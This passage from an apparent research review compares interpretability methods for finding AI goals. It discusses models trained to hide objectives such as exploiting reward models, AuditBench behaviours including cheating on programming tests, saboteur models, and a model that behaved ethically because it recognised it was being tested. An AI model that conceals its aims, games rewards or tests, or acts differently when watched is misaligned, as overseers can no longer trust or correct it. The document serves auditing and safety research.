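The observers can fairly claim to have found a unit, the character, that definitions of idealised agents had not suggested. Nothing in those definitions would lead an investigator to passages of villainous dialogue. The character explains the otherwise puzzling fact that a model trained on bad car advice would suggest robbing a bank. Researchers could also use it as a warning before the behaviour appeared and edit it afterwards, without having to define a goal.

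The observers already had theories to draw on, however. Murray Shanahan and colleagues had argued that role-play is a good way to understand language models, and Joshi and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that a mixture of personas explains when models are truthful. Both ideas come from thinking about what a system must learn to predict text by many authors. They guided what the observers looked for, much as theory guided the search for belief states, but they are theories of the training data rather than of agency.

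The critics can reply that "toxic", "sarcastic" and "evil" are old words for behaviour that any reader would recognise, so the success is little evidence about goals for which people have no word. The success also depends on the systems being chatbots, which learned from a vast amount of human writing and then learned to play one character. Anthropic gives a general account of its assistants along these lines, called the *persona selection model*. The company is confident that this account explains an important part of their behaviour, but is less sure that it explains all of it or that it will keep doing so. One open question is whether training also gives a model goals of its own, separate from those of its characters.

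A commenter on *the persona selection model* thinks it especially important to know how anyone would notice if reinforcement learning distorted a model's character. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may come to take more computing power than learning from text. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the commenter cites, this training gradually distorts the character that the model started with. Someone who monitored only familiar personas might see a helpful assistant throughout.

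The critics' argument seems right about future systems, but the findings also raise a problem for both sides, who have been asking what a network's goal is. The maze agent pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and a single message can change a chatbot's character. If goals belong to characters, a network may have no single goal, and an investigator would have to ask which characters it can play, what goals each one has, and what brings each one out.

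The observers' case would be much stronger if researchers measured a model's characters, then trained it for a long time by reward on difficult tasks, and could still use those measurements to predict what it did when it had something to gain by disobeying. Finding a feature that controls a model's choices and that nobody had a word for beforehand would also help their case. The strongest evidence for the critics would be a model that pursued the same outcome whichever character it played, while its persona features looked normal. Researchers could look for this now in models deliberately trained to have a hidden objective.

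*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes training a model on harmful examples while penalising any change in how it answers questionnaires as its other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious and the other characters stayed the same, the model would have moved towards a particular character, as the observers think. If the assistant no longer turned malicious, the "toxic persona" would look more like a symptom of damage than a character the model had adopted, and it would be a poor guide to any system's goals.

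## Testing methods on networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers can't easily tell whether the "toxic persona" causes a model's bad behaviour or only accompanies it, because nobody has an independent account of what happens inside GPT-4o. This also makes it hard to choose between methods that find different circuits for the same behaviour, since the circuit that looks more sensible may still be wrong.

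Jonas and Kording could check their results against a chip's known design. Interpretability researchers can create a similar check by choosing an algorithm, building a network that runs it, applying a method to the network and comparing the method's results with the algorithm. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

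### From a written program to weights

Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and each layer in turn adds to these lists. An attention layer moves information between positions, while a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each position separately.

One of Tracr's example programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. It has three steps. It marks each position 1 if the letter there is x and 0 otherwise, selects each position together with all earlier ones, and averages the marks over the selection. On the input "xacx" it produces these values:

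| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns each operation into a small block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers, and reserves separate places in the lists for each variable. The marking step becomes an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. Selecting and averaging become one attention layer, which gives every position a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Tracr gives the selected positions the highest score and multiplies all scores by 100. The conversion uses exponentials, so the selected positions get practically equal shares and the others almost nothing. At position 4, each of the four letters gets a share of 1/4, and the average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

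The finished network alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. A method that looks for the circuit should therefore find a path from the letters to the first MLP layer, then to the second attention layer, and then to the output. It should also find that the second attention layer uses the position numbers. An answer that includes an idle layer or misses the marking step is wrong, so researchers can check the method without judging whether its answer looks plausible.

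### Training a network to keep a circuit

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and each variable has its own place, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression that represented each position with fewer numbers. The fraction program needed only 6 numbers per position instead of 14 to work about as well as before. A compressed sorting program also became almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to store each item's destination as a single number, while the compiled version had a separate place for each possible destination. After this small amount of training, the researchers no longer had an exact account of how the network worked.

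*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to carry out the steps of a known algorithm in specified parts, so that researchers know how the networks work. The training uses *interchange interventions*, which run a network on one input but replace one part's activations with those it would have on another input. Suppose the network for the fraction program reads "xacx", but its marking layer gets the activations it would have on "aaxa". The marks become 0, 0, 1, 0, so the output should be 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. If the network still outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, it must be calculating the marks somewhere else, and training penalises it.

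An earlier version of this training never intervened on the parts outside the intended circuit, and those parts often ended up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of these parts during training and penalized any change in the output. They made 86 small transformers this way, 85 of them from Tracr programs. The transformer that runs the fraction program has weights distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

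They then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to mask. Earlier comparisons had judged these two methods mainly against circuits that people had found by hand, and could not establish which was better.

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. The networks had very small gradients (a gradient estimates how much the output changes when a part changes slightly), possibly because the team trained them until every intervention gave the right result. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. When the team set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the intended circuits affected the output. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the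 intended circuits may not be entirely correct.

### A benchmark for language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on four language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B. One track of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the connections a model needs for a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researchers keep the connections the method has chosen and give all the others the values they would have on a contrasting prompt. They score the circuit by its *faithfulness*:

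f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, and "nothing" is the model with every connection replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for "nothing", the faithfulness is 0.75. The researchers measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, and one of their summary scores is the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is best.

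The best method on average was a version of *edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection instead of running the model once for each. This version averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts. It scored 0.03 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2, where randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75.

For the same task, Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit, as in InterpBench, and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings scored 0.44. The slower but exact method of replacing every connection in turn had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. Because it is slow, the researchers had to use fewer examples, and it does not measure how connections work together. The two scores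 come from different networks and are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat faithfulness as proof that a method has found the real circuit.

In the other track, researchers write down an algorithm they think the model uses, and a method has to find where the model keeps one of the algorithm's variables. One such variable is the carry in addition, which is 1 for 17 + 25. If a method has found the carry, replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps in which the model and the written algorithm give the same answer. The table shows four example scores, averaged over the model's layers.

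| Method | Multiple choice: the answer (Gemma 2) | Multiple choice: its position (Gemma 2) | A city's continent (Gemma 2) | The carried 1 (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the variable | 95 | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder entries | 73 | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| All activations at once | 61 | 44 | 48 | 35 |

The trained directions come from *distributed alignment search*, which consistently performed best. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, because it is the only method in the comparison that uses the written algorithm to build its units. A learned mask chose the relevant entries for the autoencoder and the relevant neurons for the neuron method, but the autoencoder generally did no better and often did worse. Tests on real models had already raised doubts about the autoencoder's dictionaries,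 and this result adds to them.

No method did better than chance at finding the carried 1 in Gemma 2, and the results on Llama were weak. These scores could mean that the methods are too weak or that the models add without carrying anything, and the test can't distinguish the two. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this track from methods that can follow curved patterns in the activations. This is progress, but a more flexible method also has more ways to fit an algorithm that the model doesn't use.

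### Sparse autoencoders with a known dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has to find features without being told what they are, so using one is closer to what researchers who start from observation hope to do. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested these autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding up known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries and the correct level of sparsity.

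When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features; one matched 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active entries for each input, recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find nearly all of them. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. They mainly found the most common features, which is discouraging for an investigator looking for something an assistant rarely does.

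In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features appear only with others, as "golden retriever" would appear only with "dog". No autoencoder design recovered the features perfectly. One design, which picks entries one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features themselves. Another reconstructed the activations poorly but matched the true features best. The artificial data satisfy the assumptions about features built into the autoencoders, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model.

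Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. In the restricted versions, they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept the dictionary's directions close to random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few dictionary entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using entries to edit the model's behaviour.

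Not all of these baselines are completely random. One lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that trained dictionaries are meaningless, but it does show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the scores by training autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and checking whether the usual scores rise with the autoencoders' true quality.

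### Many explanations of one tiny network

Even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. Suppose a small network calculates XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 3a + 2b)

h₂ = max(0, 4a + 5b − 4)

Its output is 1 if h₁ − h₂ is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
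| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

One observer counts h₁ as on when it is above 1 and h₂ as on when it is above 3. With these thresholds, h₁ means "a or b", h₂ means "a and b", and the output is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Another observer sets the thresholds at 2.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂. Then h₁ is a copy of a, h₂ is a copy of b, and the last step computes the whole function, "a or b but not both". Both accounts fit every row of the table.

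The two observers predict different outputs when one neuron's value is swapped. If the network's input is 0, 1 but h₁ is given the value it has on input 1, 0, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2 and the output is 1. The first observer predicts 1, because "a or b" is still true. The second predicts 0, because he thinks both copies are now on. The first account also predicts the correct output for every other swap of a single neuron in this network.

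Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such tests leave only one explanation in trained networks. They trained a network to calculate XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons so that it was small enough to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each calculated XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates that fitted its activations, or 45,543 in total.

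They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two ways of calculating XOR and found 159 places where one or the other passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. Olah's warning applies here, because a researcher who had started with either algorithm would have found it in the network.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the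 network had less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks at once, which could reduce the problem, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects it to disappear at scale has to show why.

An observer who hopes to settle on one explanation from the data therefore needs a further standard. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter causal tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out, or checking each explanation in several ways. Another option is to accept several explanations if they all help people predict and control the network. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

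For the office assistant, what matters most is whether the surviving explanations predict different behavior. XOR has only four inputs, so explanations that fit all four make the same predictions for every input. But "it aims to help" and "it aims at high ratings" predict different behavior in new situations, and a researcher can test them there without first narrowing the list to one explanation. To change the assistant's goal, however, she also needs to know which part to edit, so the lack of a unique location is a serious problem.

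### How far a known answer can settle the dispute

These tests are better at exposing bad methods than at certifying good ones. If a method can't find a circuit in a tiny network built to contain it, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. Success is weaker evidence than failure. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating compiled networks as a minimum bar, because these networks will always be simpler than real models and fit existing ideas about transformers better.

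The tests also begin after the step that the two camps disagree about most, because someone has to write down the answer first, whether it is a program that counts letters, a carried 1 or a list of feature directions. They can therefore show whether a method recovers a kind of structure its testers already understand, but not whether it would help someone like Benson-Tilsen's explorers, who don't have the concept they need. An equivalent test for goals would need a program for aiming at high ratings, and nobody knows how to write one. Researchers can train such an aim into a model, but then they know what they trained for and not how the network carries it out.

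## Testing methods on language models with a planted objective

Researchers can use networks built from a known program to test whether a method recovers an algorithm, but these networks have nothing like a goal. To test methods for finding goals more directly, some researchers train a goal into a language model, keep it secret, and ask other people to find it. They call this an *auditing game*.

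### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model aimed to give whatever answers it believed a reward model would score highly. A *reward model* is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, which companies use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can exploit. The planted aim is therefore close to that of an office assistant that aims for high ratings.

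Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training. In the first stage, it learned from text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and some were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

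Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on preferences described in its training text that it had never been rewarded for following. This is a good reason to call the result an objective, because learning 47 separate habits would not explain the unrewarded behavior.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. Between them, the successful teams found clues in the model's training data, its behaviour, and its internals, which they analysed with sparse autoencoders. One behavioural technique was to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, not as the user.

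The fourth team's failure is weak evidence that access to internals is necessary. If access had made no difference, the single failure would still have fallen on that team one time in four. The game also can't separate the value of internals from that of training data, because the three successful teams had both.

### Replaying the audit with AI agents

People can play a game like this only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers also used this game while developing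 the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new model.

Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning, but they overlapped. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one trained on data that left out the fictional paper. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching the documents that revealed the objective.

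Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, on general text without the fictional paper. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it did not know about the 2025 game. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one describing this as a known reward-model bias. Agents could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected chocolate with the other odd behaviors.

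This is the best result so far for finding the cause of a planted behaviour from a model's internals, but the researchers read the layer where others had already located a reward-model feature in this model. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing a new model would not know which layer to read.

The agents' expectations also affected how well they did. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than those that could search everything. Those with all the data assumed that the fault lay in the later training and searched mostly there. Those with only the first-stage documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once.

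### AuditBench

One model is a narrow basis for comparing methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing indignation about the dignity of inanimate objects.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour. The weaker form of this training used only examples of answers that kept the behaviour hidden, and the stronger form also penalised answers that revealed it.

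The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it offered ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Researchers call tools that read or change a model's internals *white-box*, and tools that use only its inputs and outputs *black-box*. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box:

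| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. After the stronger concealment training, they were on average worse than chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt results because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent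 investigated those faults.

Some tools worked well on particular behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when someone raised specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With either of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

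The agent's failures bear most directly on the dispute. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Autoencoder features pointed strongly to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another model grew steadily peppier during a conversation. The agent read summaries that described this directly and mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy and thinking of the right one is hard, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen argues about his explorers. They also expect some of the gap to close as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available.

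### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. In others, it answered questions about a model's hidden instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text.

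They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep a secret, though no oracle had been trained on activations from such a model. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, where the model followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best method of any kind.

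Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little to go on. In later tests, they performed near chance at detecting whether a model was changing its answer to please the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traces much of that failure to the oracles' tendency to answer "No" to everything, which made them right exactly half the time. But the oracles leaned further towards "Yes" when the model was trying to please the user. Given one such case and one ordinary case, an oracle ranked them correctly 83% of the time, so it had information that its yes-or-no answers didn't show.

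Invented answers are harder to fix. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten were the same. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases had an accepted answer. An oracle can also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, in which case it may add nothing to what a careful reader could learn from the transcript.

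Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% either way. They trust an unprompted description more than an answer, because an oracle can use the details in a question to make up a story. This is a problem for the theory-first view. A theory of goals would give investigators better questions to ask, but an oracle asked whether a model is maximising its ratings may agree only because the question suggests it.

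### Traces left by narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports white-box methods. The researchers examined 33 models, 20 of which they had trained themselves, with narrow training on subjects such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They gave 10,000 web texts to each model and to the original it came from. At each of the first five positions in the texts, they subtracted the original's average activations from the trained model's, much as one would to compute a persona vector. The result, **δ**, revealed the subject of the training even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had been trained only on lists of numbers that another, cat-loving model had produced. When the researchers converted its **δ** into words, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten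 most likely. Adding a multiple of **δ** to a model's activations made it write text much like its training data.

An AI agent that received these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without them, which could ask 50 questions, managed 39%. The comparison between white-box and black-box methods therefore depends heavily on the models:

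| Test | With internals | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | 3 of 3, also with training data | 0 of 1 |
| Minder and colleagues, 33 models | 91% | 39% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents, weaker concealment | 46.9%, average of five tools | 40.2% with chat, 86.6% with the best tool |

The rates are not directly comparable, since Minder and colleagues counted finding the right subject as a success, while Sheshadri and colleagues required finding the behaviour itself. The agents in the second row also had the advantage of being able to subtract the original model's activations, which no AuditBench tool allowed.

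Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always predicting text about cakes, even at the start of a web page about something else. They tested this by resetting the activations along **δ** to their original values. All three models got worse at predicting their narrow training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

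Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. One unrelated document for every ten narrow ones weakened them a great deal, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Some models then also learned the intended facts less well. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few traces or none.

The main confound in tests with planted objectives is that researchers plant the goal quickly with concentrated training data, which itself leaves traces in the model. A goal that developed over months of varied training might leave no such traces, and a method that relies on them would then find nothing. AuditBench's results are consistent with this, since white-box tools helped with models trained on 40,000 documents about one behaviour and hardly helped when half the training consisted of ordinary conversations.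 This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups of models differ in other ways too.

The 2025 model has a related weakness, because its training data included a paper that named and explained its objective. When a description of the model's activations mentions known reward-model biases, or even Oxford, the method may be retrieving that explanation, which would not exist for a goal that developed by accident.

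### Objectives that testers can name

The theory-first objection to all these games is that the testers could already describe what they had planted, so the games can't show whether an investigator would recognise a goal she has no concept of. This is explicit in AuditBench, where the agent wins if one of its ten guesses matches a one-line description of what was planted.

Exploiting a reward model is a familiar worry among AI safety researchers, so the teams that studied the 2025 model already knew the idea behind it. This weakens the case a supporter of starting with observation might make, that the idea was not obvious and the teams worked back to it from scattered habits. The misread clues in AuditBench suggest that even familiar behaviours can go unrecognised. They don't show that a theory of agency would have helped, since an agent that mistakes enthusiasm for flattery mostly needs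 to read more carefully.

### A trial with unfamiliar objectives

A randomised trial could test the objection. People outside both camps would invent 80 objectives that have no existing name and write each as a program that scores conversations. For example, an assistant might try to keep the number of the user's unresolved questions constant by fully answering one question and then raising another. An investigator might report that the assistant is sometimes helpful and sometimes evasive without seeing that both behaviours come from the same aim.

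The researchers planting the objectives would train each one into a model through rewards, using no documents that describe it, and would mix in at least as much unrelated data. They would check that the model still pursued the objective in new situations. They would show sample conversations to a separate group of readers and drop any objective that most of the readers could state immediately.

The trial would randomly assign the 80 models to two groups of 40. The same kind of AI agent would investigate every model, with the same tools and the same amount of time. In one group, the agent would also get a written theory of what to look for. Theory-first researchers would write the theory before any objectives were planted, and it would have to be about goals in general. In the other group, the agent would get practical auditing advice of the same length, so that the groups differed only in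 the theory.

Both arms should also contain some harmless models, so that an agent can't do well by always reporting a hidden aim. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent, in which a human auditor had two hours to classify five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. He started from about 2,100 conversations produced by an automated agent and classified all five models correctly. But he thought there was a real chance that the harmless models were saboteurs, since they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The agent's own summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging hid the incriminating conversations.

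An editor would first rewrite each report in plain language, so that words such as "utility function" don't reveal which arm of the study it came from. A grader who knew neither the arm nor the objective would then use the report to predict which of two answers the model gives in 20 new situations, so the report would not need to name the objective. Guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 would be a reasonable pass mark. The people who planted the objective would choose situations where it predicts different answers from a list of the model's visible habits, because otherwise a good list of habits could pass.

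Suppose the theory raises the success rate from 40% to 70%. The usual formula for the number of models in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.7 − 0.4)²

n = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09 = 39.2

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. About 40 models per arm are therefore enough, provided each has its own objective. If researchers planted each objective in four models, as AuditBench does with its behaviours, and results for the four had a correlation of 0.5, each arm would need 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as many models, or 98.

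The assumed improvement is large. The best tool in AuditBench raised success from 35.5% to 58%, and unfamiliar objectives would probably be harder to find. The trial would need about 170 models per arm to detect a rise from 40% to 55%. That is still small compared with the number of investigations in AuditBench, but training 340 models on separate objectives would be a lot of work.

| Solved with theory, of 40 | Solved without, of 40 | What the observers would have to accept | What the theorists would have to accept |
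|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 16 | Investigators miss many goals that a theory would help them recognise | Observation alone still finds some unfamiliar goals |
| 28 | 28 | Nothing new | Investigators can recognise unfamiliar planted goals without a theory |
| 4 | 4 | Their methods fail on unfamiliar goals | Their present theory doesn't help |
| 16 | 28 | Nothing new | Their present theory misleads investigators |

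The second result would leave some room for argument, because with 40 models per arm a tie is compatible with an advantage of up to about 20 percentage points for either approach. The third would be the hardest to interpret, because theorists could say it shows the need for a better theory and observers could say it shows the need for better tools.

Theorists might refuse the trial because their theory isn't finished. That would be consistent, but it would also mean that nobody can yet use the theory to direct an inspection. A better objection is that even an unfamiliar objective has to be one that somebody could write as a program. The trial would therefore test investigators on goals they had no concept for, but not on goals that nobody has a concept for.

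## Whether either approach can work on stronger systems in time

The trial would compare observation and theory on existing models. Many theory-first researchers worry mainly about far more capable systems, and no experiment on existing models can show directly how well a method will work on those systems. It also can't show whether either programme will finish before they arrive.

### The argument that methods will stop working

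In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, predicted that an AI system's abilities will at some point start improving quickly in many subjects at once, including ones far from its training. He doesn't expect the system's good behaviour to spread in the same way. He calls this change the *sharp left turn*.

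He draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once people became capable enough, they invented birth control. Much of their new ability came from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If an AI system also gains most of its ability outside training, its developers may not be able to correct its goals quickly with more training.

Soares illustrates the problem for interpretability by imagining scientists who scan mammal brains throughout evolution. By the time primates appear, the scientists have decoded the visual cortex and understand fairly well what an animal sees. Then one species develops an internal language and starts to reason about topology, and the scanner does little to help the scientists follow its thoughts. A decoder that could follow those thoughts would have to be very capable itself, and the scientists would need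 some reason to trust its reports.

Soares thinks interpretability could solve this problem only if three demanding conditions were met. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the change, the system's design would have to let people aim it at a concept they chose, and the tools would have to give people enough understanding to do so. He doubts each condition will be met, but he strongly supports interpretability research because better tools would help with other plans. He is not much more hopeful about theory. He thinks Wentworth's programme is aimed at the right problem, but it depends on a hypothesis about shared concepts that he doesn't believe.

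Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that the argument was too vague to guide research. His group wanted to train a *reporter*, a second system that describes what a model knows, and to update it as training changed the model. If the reporter is accurate before a small change to the model, researchers only have to find one that is accurate just after it, and repeat this at every step. He wanted an example of a kind of thinking that would make the plan fail. Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely may be the hard part, so people who work only on failures they can already describe may never get to that part.

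Christiano's plan depends on something correcting the reporter's errors. If the reporter lost 0.1% of its remaining accuracy at each of 1,000 updates and nothing restored it, about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) would remain. Researchers can easily use new examples at every stage to check a reporter that detects French, but they have no such examples for "this assistant aims at high ratings".

Soares also says his view doesn't predict much more warning before the change than people already have. Smooth progress therefore can't refute his view, but this also makes the view hard to support.

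### What happened when models changed

Behavioural tests are the clearest recent case of a method failing on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's usual alignment tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

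To fix the tests, Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

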